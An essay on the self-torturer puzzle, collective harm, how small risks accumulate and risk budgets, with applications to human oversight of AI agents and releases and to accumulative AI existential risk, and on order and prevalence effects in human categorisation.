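When the man reaches the setting he chose, however, he would still prefer to take one more step. Asgeirsson explains that Quinn therefore gives up what he calls the Principle of Strategic Readjustment, which allows an agent to change plans whenever this would better serve his preferences. On Quinn's view, the earlier decision binds the man much as a promise would.

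Quinn holds that "better than" is transitive even though rational preference is not, which is why preference alone cannot be a complete guide to action. Larry Temkin has challenged the transitivity of "better than" itself. He starts with two years of torture and claims that any pain is better than one that is only slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Repeating the comparison leads to an immensely long period of discomfort no worse than a hangnail, and each stage is supposedly worse than the one before. Yet most people would choose the hangnail over the torture, however long their lives were. Temkin long favoured concluding that "better than" isn't transitive, though he now treats the case as a dilemma with no agreed answer.

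Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagine someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. If 26 is acceptable and she prefers it, it is hard to see why the change was irrational. Michael Bratman answers that she should expect to regret it. Once she has dropped one plan, she has little reason to think she will keep another, so she will probably end up at the top of the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has a very good reason to stop before the top, because the top is plainly unacceptable. Bratman's prediction seems wrong about an ideally rational agent but often right about dieters and companies.

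In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that advancing would always best satisfy the self-torturer's preferences, but denies that this settles what he ought to do.

### Can a step hurt if nobody feels it?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn's argument fails at an earlier point. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report their reasoning, they deny that neighbouring settings are really indistinguishable. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders, giving each a description such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". She then receives a record of how often she used each description for each setting. Since she describes the lowest and highest settings very differently, the frequencies must change somewhere between neighbours. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7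 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. She should treat this as evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more on average, and at some point that extra pain will outweigh the payment.

This is a good answer for anyone who can keep such a record. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, and that the words she would use on other occasions do not change that. They also point out that the puzzle remains even if each step adds a barely noticeable pain, because most people would accept that for a large sum (their version pays $100,000 a step) but would not accept agony for any sum. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect the payments to lose their appeal as she gets richer. But before that happens, she might reach the point where she would give back all the money to be free of the pain, and the experimenters could always raise the payments.

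The objection Tenenbaum and Raffman press hardest involves smoking. Suppose that each cigarette does no cumulative damage but carries a tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade-off is then the same for every cigarette, so someone who follows standard decision theory and has stable preferences must either smoke every one or refuse every one. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is rational to smoke a few and then quit. Standard theory can be defended better than they allow. The chance of cancer from a hundred cigarettes is never more than a hundred times the chance from one, so if each cigarette is worth its risk and the pleasure doesn't fade, the hundred are worth their combined risk too. A smoker who thinks the whole habit is not worth it has therefore overvalued some of the single cigarettes, perhaps by rounding their risk down to zero.

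### Projects that no single act completes

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with two cases in which the series seems to matter and the single step does not.

Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make it worse by an amount he cannot feel, and they will never make another offer. Almost everyone thinks he may take the money. But if the self-torturer ought to refuse the same trade at the same level of pain, the difference must lie in the further offers she can expect. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore require any solution to meet a condition they call Non-Segmentation: she must stop before the last setting in the series, but in an isolated choice she must, or at least may, turn the dial.

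In the other case, an amnesiac faces the whole series but forgets each step as soon as he has taken it. He thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable every time he turns the dial, but he ends up in agony. A review board is in much the same position if it sees only the latest request to extend an AI agent's running time and has no record of earlier extensions.

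To explain these judgments, Tenenbaum and Raffman introduce vague projects, which nobody completes at any definite moment. Writing a book, for example, takes many hours, but no particular hour is necessary. The author could have read one more newspaper article that Sunday afternoon and still have finished, but if she had read the paper every time she preferred it to writing, she would never have written the book. Someone who has to buy milk on a route with seven shops must go into the seventh after walking past the other six, whereas the author never reaches an hour in which she has to write.

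On their account, a vague project imposes one requirement and grants many permissions. The author must write often enough to finish an acceptable book. At any given moment she may write, even if reading the newspaper would be more pleasant and would not affect the book. The self-torturer has two such projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. The second permits her to stop, and the first prevents her from using that permission too early. She is rational if she ends up with acceptable amounts of money and freedom from pain. If she turns the dial all the way up, her whole course of action is irrational, although it may be impossible to identify a single irrational turn. Barry may take the injection because a single offer does not threaten his project of living without much pain.

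This is close to Raffman's view that a vague word has many permitted stopping places, and it has a similar weakness because it gives no way to choose among them. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer to someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web and "simply" stops in time to finish. Many people do behave this way, but it would be poor guidance for an institution. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning solution and the appeal to vague projects incomplete.

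### Is it only a heap argument?

Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that decision theory may not need changing if the puzzle is a sorites paradox. The paper starts from an example by Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and something less, so he can always put off fetching the next one, and he never begins.

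Elson first makes the case precise. A cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units to the shepherd. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he loses 4 units because he misses an episode of a television programme he enjoys. He has ten hours. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until dark, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he starts half an hour later, he will move 14 stones, lose 56 units and have no cairn. Judging one half-hour at a time works well here, because waiting is better at every point except the last one that leaves time for 15 stones.

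In the ordinary case, "cairn" is vague and nobody can identify which stone makes the difference. But the claim that waiting is always better is equivalent to the claim that one stone never makes the difference, which almost every theory of vagueness rejects. So decision theory does not imply that the shepherd should wait all day.

The self-torturer is harder to treat this way because she ought to stop long before the last bearable pain. She has to judge whether each increase in pain is worth the money. Elson replies that this comparison can be vague too, and illustrates the comparison with a precise model. Suppose that at setting x the money adds 5x to her welfare and the pain subtracts about 1.331 to the power of x. At setting 10 she gains 50 and loses about 17.5, which leaves 32.5. At setting 11 she gains 55 and loses about 23.3, which leaves 31.7, so she should stop at 10. By setting 16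 she gains only 80 and loses about 97, so she would be better off with the device switched off.

Real people's preferences are not as exact as this, and Elson thinks the peak is spread over a range of settings. It is borderline whether she has done as well as possible at any setting in that range, and she definitely has not at any setting outside it. On this view, she should simply pick a setting in the range. Quinn would have her stop in roughly the same region, as would Tenenbaum and Raffman, but only Quinn says she must choose the setting beforehand.

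Asgeirsson denies that Quinn's case is a sorites. In an ordinary sorites, speakers' independent reasons for accepting each statement weaken and eventually run out, after which only the tolerance principle gives them a reason to continue. In Quinn's case the independent reasons never run out. Someone who arrived at setting 700 with no knowledge of the earlier steps could see that the next step offers $10,000 for no felt increase in pain. The principle that the next step is always worth taking only summarizes 1,000 such observations, so rejecting it means rejecting a feature of the story.

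He supports this by testing the puzzle against Elia Zardini's logic, in which each use of *modus ponens* is valid but a long chain of them need not be. This logic is one of the most radical ways to block the heap argument, but it doesn't block Quinn's puzzle, because the puzzle doesn't depend on such a chain.

Asgeirsson seems right about the story as Quinn tells it, but his observations depend on the assumption that a step that makes no felt difference does no harm. That assumption is false in Elson's model, where the step from 999 to 1,000 is a terrible bargain. Asgeirsson finds that hard to believe when the two settings feel the same. Elson admits that he has set imperceptible steps aside. He also concedes that if pain is bad only because of how it feels, a truly imperceptible increase is a problem for every view, and that no one has fully explained the puzzle.

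### "My step changed nothing"

Moral philosophers have argued about imperceptible steps for decades, usually through cases in which many people take one step each. The best-known case is Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from 1984. At first, each of a thousand torturers turns up one victim's pain machine by a thousand notches. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand victims' machines by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

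Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks examples like this are usually misdescribed. He collects several less shocking ones. In one, factories spread their smoke so widely that nobody inhales more than one molecule from any single chimney. In another, villagers each take one extra fish from a lake until the fish die out. These cases are a problem for consequentialists, who judge an act by whether things would have gone better without it, because the combined result is clearly bad but each participant can apparently say that his own act changed nothing.

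Some philosophers would give each participant an equal share of the blame for the total. Kagan rejects this as creative bookkeeping, since a share of the total does not show what any one act did. He argues that the acts do make a difference, most simply when some of them trigger a larger effect. Suppose that a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the count should expect her purchase to add 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken. Kagan extends this to experiences like pain. If a victim would report no pain at the first notch and agony at the last, her report must change at some notch along the way.

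Nefsky, who named the issue the Problem of Collective Harm, disagrees. She doubts that every case contains a trigger. Where the outcome is vague, there may be no single act that moves anyone from one side of it to the other, and a change in what a victim reports need not mean that the pain changed at that notch. *What Is the Point of Helping?* discusses the reverse of Parfit's case, in which many people could each add a little water to a supply for the wounded, and calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the opposite view, that in every such case either many acts make very small differences or a few acts trigger large ones, with much the same expected effect either way.

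The arithmetic at the start of this section supports Kagan on one point. If a victim's pain at each notch has a place on a single scale, some notch must have made it worse. Supervaluationists and epistemicists would both accept that, despite the vagueness, some press increased the pain, even if nobody can say which. The thousand torturers therefore cannot all be right to say "my press changed nothing". A torturer who has no idea which notch is his should expect to add about a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much pain as his predecessor caused alone.

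Nefsky's doubts are stronger when people know something about how close they are to a trigger. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes how she uses Mark Budolfson's argument about buffers in supply chains. A shopper who knows that a shop routinely throws away surplus chickens can be fairly sure that she is nowhere near a trigger, so the average effect of a purchase overstates the difference she can expect to make. The same could be true of a single approval for an AI agent, if the approver has evidence that the danger is still far off. But that evidence would not justify the same assumption at every step, because the approvals gradually use up the buffer.

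Chrisoula Andreou has applied Quinn's puzzle to environmental damage to show that these outcomes don't require a crowd of selfish people. A community that acted as one agent, and that valued both clean air and the benefits of industry, could still pollute until the damage was ruinous, because the benefit of each additional bit of pollution would seem to outweigh the harm. Agreement among its members would not prevent this if they agreed only on each next step.

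### When to judge the series instead of the step

Judging steps one at a time is safe when the choice is isolated, as it is for Barry, or when the decisive step is known, as it is for the shepherd who needs exactly 15 stones. It is also safe if people can easily undo a step and its effects. The self-torturer would have no problem if he could turn the dial down again once it began to hurt. Finally, it is safe if someone can measure all the harm each step does, including the part that nobody feels, because then no one needs to judge the total separately.

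Judging each step separately fails when the harm depends on the total, the effects of earlier steps remain, more steps will be offered, and the harm added by one step is too small for the person judging it to detect. The benefit of each step is usually easy to see, so each step seems worth taking. This can happen to an operator who extends an agent's running time by a minute whenever a user asks, if longer runs do lasting damage that she cannot attribute to any single minute.

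She can judge the series better if she can tell that some distant point is unacceptable and can compare points far enough apart to notice a difference. She may be able to decide whether she would move directly from 60 minutes to 480, even if 240 and 241 look the same to her. She also needs a record of the steps already taken and the authority to refuse the next one. If several stopping places are acceptable, she can pick one before the requests arrive.

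The self-torturer, unlike her, can try the higher settings every week and then return to where he was, so he can find out how painful they are before committing himself. She cannot try out an irreversible accident, and when the harm is a small chance of disaster instead of a steady pain, she has to work out the risk of the whole series without trying it.

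## How fast do small acceptable risks add up?

The operator can calculate the risk of a whole series if she has an estimate for each step. Suppose that each extension of the agent's running time carries a chance p of an irreversible accident, so the chance of getting through it safely is 1 − p. If the extensions are independent, meaning that what happens at one does not change the chances at the others, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

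1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each extension carries a 0.1 per cent risk of an accident, the risk of at least one accident over 100 extensions is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. That risk reaches 50 per cent after 693 extensions.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, multiplying the risk per step by the number of steps is accurate enough. For 100 steps at 0.1 per cent, it gives 10 per cent instead of 9.5, because it counts a series with two accidents twice. An accident becomes as likely as not after roughly 0.693/p steps, where p is the risk per step and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 69 steps at 1 per cent and about 6,900 at 0.01 per cent.

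The risk may also grow with each step. Suppose the first step carries a risk of 0.01 per cent and each later step is a tenth riskier than the one before. The fiftieth step then has a risk of 0.01 × 1.1^49, or about 1.07 per cent. Multiplying the 50 chances of safety together gives about 89 per cent, so the total risk is about 11 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if every step had a risk of 0.01 per cent. The first 25 steps account for slightly less than one percentage point of the 11 per cent, while the last seven carry almost as much risk as the other 43. Doubling the risk of the first 25 steps would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of more than five.

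### When the steps share a cause

Separate steps often depend on the same safeguard. If 100 AI releases all rely on one filter to block dangerous requests, a flaw in the filter threatens all of them, so the formula for independent risks no longer applies. However the risks are related, the total risk cannot be more than the sum of the individual risks or less than the largest of them. For 100 releases at 0.1 per cent each, it is between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

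The total is 0.1 per cent if all the risk comes from one flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and would cause a disaster at every release. It is 10 per cent if no two of the disasters could both happen. If half of each release's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from causes specific to that release, the total is about 4.9 per cent.

"The risks aren't independent" is a fair objection to the figure of 9.5 per cent, but it does not show that the total risk is negligible. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 whether or not the releases share a flaw. A shared flaw can make it less likely that any disaster happens, but if the flaw exists, 100 disasters happen together.

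### What a clean record shows

Without an estimate of p, people tend to rely on experience. Suppose a company has made 100 releases without a disaster. To find the highest risk per release that is still compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence, one solves

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 2.95 per cent. With any higher risk, a clean run of 100 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. If the risk really were 2.95 per cent, the next 100 releases would have a 95 per cent chance of including a disaster.

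The record doesn't show that the risk is that high. The company would see 100 clean releases in a row about 90 per cent of the time if the risk were 0.1 per cent, and about 37 per cent of the time if it were 1 per cent, so the record is poor evidence for choosing between the two. The upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so the company would need about 3,000 clean releases to rule out risks above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out those above 0.01 per cent.

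These figures also assume that the risk never changes. In the series where the risk grows, the chance of an accident is 1 per cent over the first 25 steps and about 10 per cent over the remaining 25.

### Limiting each step or limiting the total

A per-step limit restricts the risk of each decision but not the number of decisions, so a limit of 0.1 per cent permits a thousand releases as readily as one. A risk budget restricts the total, and each step uses up part of it. A budget of 1 per cent over 100 equal steps allows about 0.01 per cent for each. The total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, so dividing the budget this way keeps the total within it even if the steps share a cause.

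In the growing series, a limit of 1 per cent per step would permit the first 49 steps, which together carry a risk of about 10 per cent. A budget of 1 per cent for total risk would run out after step 25, when the risk of a single step is still only about 0.1 per cent.

A risk budget has to cover a definite period. If an organisation renews a 1 per cent budget every year and uses all of it, the total risk over 50 years is about 39 per cent. An endless series of steps can stay within 1 per cent only if the risks shrink fast enough, for example if the first step uses half the budget, the next a quarter, and so on. If the steps are independent and each carries the same risk, however small, an accident eventually becomes almost certain.

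Safety regulators in older industries often express their limits as rates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

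Such a rate is still a per-step limit, where the step is an hour or a year. A failure condition exactly at the aviation limit would have a 1 per cent chance of occurring in 10 million flight-hours, and a 9.5 per cent chance in 100 million. Someone who lived for 40 years with a nuclear risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would face a total risk of about 0.4 per cent. But a yearly limit has an advantage over a limit on each decision, because an operator cannot get round it by dividing one large change into ten small ones. All ten count towards the same year's limit.

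Koessler and colleagues also imagine an AI company that deploys a system even though this increases the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by 0.01 per cent. A company that did this 100 times would use up a risk budget of about 1 per cent, if each deployment added a separate 0.01 percentage points. However, they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions by themselves, and errors in the estimates would also affect any budget based on them.

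### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, face a version of this problem when an act only *might* be of the forbidden kind. They would forbid almost everything if any risk were too much, and almost nothing if only certainty counted. The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person.

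Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Tarsney recounts their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers on different paths down a mountain will each set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. Under the marksman's moral theory, he must kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but never kill the innocent. He doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is then below the threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, which is above it.

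Two acts can each be permissible but clearly not permissible together. In an example from *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010), a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off, because one cut changes what the other will do. But shooting one skier doesn't change the effect of shooting the other, so it is hard to see how two permissible shots could be forbidden together.

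An absolutist could apply the threshold to sequences of acts as well as to single ones, in effect setting a moral risk budget. Huemer's main objection is that this rule would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is less than a thousandth of the threshold, or 0.005 per cent in this example. If every case were right at that limit, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass the 5 per cent threshold after 1,026 convictions. Over millions of trials, the courts would almost certainly punish somebody innocent.

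Huemer also asks whose risks should count. If everyone's risks count, each conviction by one jury makes it harder for other juries to convict. If only a juror's own risks count, a juror who has already helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence must demand stronger proof the next time than a juror who has not. These are good objections to a personal risk budget that no benefit can override. They have less force against an institution that sets its budget in advance, compares it with the benefits and divides it among the decisions it expects to make.

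Tarsney instead judges only single choices. A combination is then permissible if each choice in it is, so the marksman may shoot both skiers. Smith and Jackson anticipate something like this by supposing that he can hit both with one bullet, which looks like a single act with a 7.84 per cent risk. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could have spared either skier. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he has one choice, and its risk exceeds the threshold, so he may not shoot. Whether he may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether he could have fired two instead, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. The view also sets no limit on accumulated risk, since any number of choices just below the threshold would be permissible together.

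Huemer considers another solution, a rule that limits the risk to each *person*. It would permit shooting both skiers, because they are different people. But suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 per cent, so the rule permits the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

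None of this establishes where the threshold should be, or why a 27 per cent risk should be fine and a 28 per cent risk forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a value. In one example, a man would enjoy a football game more than helping a friend paint her house, but he may have promised to help. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that he promised is at least 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint. Below 50 per cent, this argument no longer shows that he should. But Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't be content with a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person.

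Huemer concludes that we should give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen would count against an act with weight W, a chance p of one counts with weight p × W. A hundred such risks then weigh a hundred times as much as one, however we group them. This removes the paradox, as long as people don't round p × W down to zero when p is tiny.

### Ignoring tiny risks

Many people think such rounding is sensible. Risk assessors call risks too small to consider *de minimis*, and some philosophers recommend treating every probability below a threshold as zero. Without rounding, an absolutist could hardly leave the house, because almost any action carries some small risk, and a mugger could get anyone's wallet by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely he was to deliver it.

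The problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how one divides the risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who must not kill civilians, each with a missile to test. Both missiles have a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray, and both commanders may ignore probabilities below 0.3 per cent. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't ignore the risk and must not fire. Doris's would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, with a 0.2 per cent chance of each, so she may ignore both possibilities and fire. With enough subdivisions, a commander could ignore a risk of any size.

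The same thing can happen with gains. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which the player receives a random whole number of dollars, from −1 to some large number. If the highest prize is $998, each of the 1,000 outcomes has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The game is worth about $498 on average, but a player who ignores every probability below 0.3 per cent ignores every possible result. Pruss takes this as a reason to amend the rule rather than abandon it.

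One could lower the threshold whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because its chance of going astray is slightly less than 0.3 per cent. Suppose a successful test would also win him one of many different prizes. Each prize is too improbable to count unless he lowers the threshold, but then the risk to civilians counts too. Offering Morris a prize would therefore make the test impermissible.

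Rounding down also hides differences between small risks. Barrington's doctor may ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000. She has two vaccines, one with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and the other with a 1 in a million chance, and the rule gives her no reason to choose the safer one. Barrington suggests judging an act by the total probability that it will violate a duty, instead of judging each possible outcome separately, which would treat Boris and Doris alike.

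Even a correct total of the risk from each act can leave out the risks from other acts and to other people. If each of ten million people faces an independent 1 in a million chance of death from the same product, about ten of them will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that the principle either recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or is unusable for people with ordinary limits on their reasoning and information. Aven and Seif have defended it as a practical way to handle risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer this defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, having argued earlier that the principle fails whether people apply it locally or globally. Choosing between local and global application is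 like choosing between a per-step limit and a budget. Checking one risk at a time misses the total, but checking the total requires information about all the other risks, which few people have.

A risk can be small enough for each individual to ignore but too large for the population to ignore, so a prospect that seems better for every person may still be worse overall. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* uses this mismatch to block an argument in population ethics. It also gives someone who approves a product for ten million people a reason to calculate the risk for the whole population.

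### When small harms make one another worse

The formula at the start of this section gives the chance that at least one of many possible accidents happens, where any one of them would be a disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different kind of accumulation, in which no single event is disastrous on its own. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on AI have usually imagined these risks coming from a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

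Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

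Adding up separate estimates would badly understate a risk like this. Suppose a continental blackout and a financial collapse each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in some period. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.01 per cent. If a blackout raises the chance of a financial collapse to 50 per cent, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent, or 50 times as high. These figures are illustrative, and Kasirzadeh's model is qualitative. In the model, as with the self-torturer's dial, earlier damage remains when the next step comes, but here it also makes the next step more harmful.

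Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, as an existential risk requires.

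Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model, such as a single runaway machine, leaves it out. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would have to recognise when the accumulated damage was becoming dangerous. She leaves it to other work to set those critical thresholds, and lists how to find early warning signals as an open question.

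## Where do people switch labels along a gradual series?

Kasirzadeh's monitoring bodies have to switch from one answer to another at some point, and so does the operator who answers a series of questions about her agent's minutes. Psychologists have studied where people switch, mostly with colours, because experimenters can make the steps between two colours as small as they like.

We might naturally expect people to switch late. An operator who has just accepted 240 minutes may feel bound to accept 241, and might end up accepting durations she would have refused if she had seen them in isolation. This is hysteresis, which means keeping the starting label for longer when cases come in order than when they come in random order. Suppose someone sees 15 shades between green and blue in random order, and calls shades 1 to 7 green and the rest blue. With hysteresis, she might say "green" up to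 shade 9 when she starts from the green end, and "blue" down to shade 6 when she starts from the blue end. Contextualist theories like Kamp's make this result seem likely.

In an unpublished pilot study, Raffman and colleagues had participants label a series of patches running from blue to green. When a participant switched to "green", the order reversed, and she kept using "green" for earlier shades that she had just called blue. Raffman's theory predicts this, because it holds that a speaker who switches also changes her view of the neighbouring cases. But an unpublished pilot is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether people switch late in the first place.

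### Colours in order

In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley tested where people switch labels along two series of 15 shades, one between blue and green and the other between yellow and orange. They ran two experiments, with 19 and 26 participants, and showed the shades both in random order and in sequence. In one task, participants chose between two colour names, and in another they said whether a single colour name applied. In a third task, which used no names, they chose which of two colour samples shown alongside each shade matched it better.

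Égré and colleagues looked for hysteresis but found the opposite effect, called enhanced contrast. In both naming tasks, people dropped the starting label earlier in an ordered series than in random order. Someone who started at the green end would call a shade in the middle blue, even though a person coming from the other end would call it green. Égré and colleagues found no effect of order in the matching task.

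Kalmus had already reported an order effect in colour naming in 1979. The names people gave to coloured light depended on whether its wavelength had just been increasing or decreasing.

The pilot seems to conflict with enhanced contrast, because its participants kept saying "green" on the way back instead of dropping it early. This may be because they reversed direction among the borderline shades, just after switching to "green", so returning to "blue" at once would have contradicted the answer they had just given. In the ordered series of Égré and colleagues, people started from a clear case, so they had no recent switch to stay consistent with.

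The matching result might mean that order affects how people use words and not how they see colours. But participants had the same two samples to compare each shade with, so they had less reason to compare it with the ones before it. If looking at a lot of green makes the next shade look bluer, it would also make the samples look bluer, and the two changes might cancel out. With so few participants, the experiments could also have missed a small order effect in matching.

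### Strict and tolerant uses of a word

Égré and colleagues use the strict-tolerant account of vagueness to explain enhanced contrast. Égré and Ripley had developed this account with Pablo Cobreros and Robert van Rooij. It gives a vague word a strict use and a tolerant use in addition to its ordinary classical one. Suppose again that shades 1 to 7 are classically green and 8 to 15 are classically blue, and that shades are similar if they are at most one step apart. A shade is *strictly* green if every shade similar to it is classically green, and *tolerantly* green if at least one is.

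| | Strictly | Tolerantly |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |
| Blue | 9 to 15 | 7 to 15 |

Shades 7 and 8 are the borderline cases. Both are tolerantly green and tolerantly blue, but neither is strictly green or strictly blue.

Enhanced contrast follows if people use the starting word strictly and the new word tolerantly. A speaker moving from the green end switches to "blue" at shade 7, but when she moves from the blue end, she switches to "green" at shade 8.

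The same distinction lets the account keep tolerance without the paradox. Any neighbour of a strictly green shade is at least tolerantly green, so if shade 6 is strictly green, shade 7 is at least tolerantly green. The same step from 7 to 8 would require 7 to be strictly green, which it isn't. Each step is valid, but its conclusion is too weak to serve as the premise of the next. The account must therefore give up the rule that chaining valid steps always produces a valid argument.

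This fits the data, but the strict and tolerant uses alone do not predict it. If people used the starting word tolerantly and the new word strictly, they would say "green" up to shade 8 from one end and "blue" down to shade 7 from the other, which is hysteresis. Égré and colleagues therefore add a ranking of which uses speakers prefer, of the kind linguists use, and most of the explanation depends on it.

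Enhanced contrast is mildly reassuring about forced marches. If "acceptable" behaves like "green", an operator who starts at one minute and works up will begin refusing at a shorter duration than she would if the durations came in random order. But if she starts at a week and works down, she will stop saying "unacceptable" at a longer duration, and may approve one she would have refused on the way up.

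### When the mix of cases changes

Most people who classify things for a living see cases in mixed order, and over the months one kind may become rarer or more common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how such changes in frequency affect what people include in a category.

In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as "blue" or "not blue". The dots came from a range of 100 shades between very purple and very blue, and each appeared for half a second. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the share of blue dots was the same for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 per cent, where it stayed from dot 351 onwards. The first group judged each shade much the same way at the end as at the beginning. By the end, the second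 group was calling dots blue that it had called "not blue" at the start. The change was in the middle of the range, and students still agreed about the very blue and very purple dots.

The effect persisted despite several attempts to prevent it. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common. In another, 91 students each judged 800 dots. The researchers asked some of them to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of those a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Students' concept of blue widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots. The instruction alone did not help. With the bonus added, the effect was about 30 per cent smaller than with no instruction, as measured by the coefficient in the researchers' statistical model. Concepts widened about as much when the share of blue dots fell abruptly from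 50 to 6 per cent as when it fell gradually, so people were not merely failing to notice a slow change.

Levari and colleagues then tested more complex categories. In one experiment, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces as "threat" or "no threat". When threatening faces became rare, the students began to answer "threat" for faces they had earlier labelled "no threat".

In the experiment most like a safety review, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had classed each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical using ratings from several hundred other people. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant, tell them that it relieves itching, and record their reactions when it caused itching instead. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students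 rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

It is debatable whether any of this is a mistake. Levari and colleagues think a shopper should widen her idea of "ripe" when yellow bananas run out, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They also accept that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. On Raffman's later view, a student's early and late uses of "blue" could both be permissible. But an applicant can fairly complain if a board rejects her proposal in the afternoon when it would have approved it in the morning.

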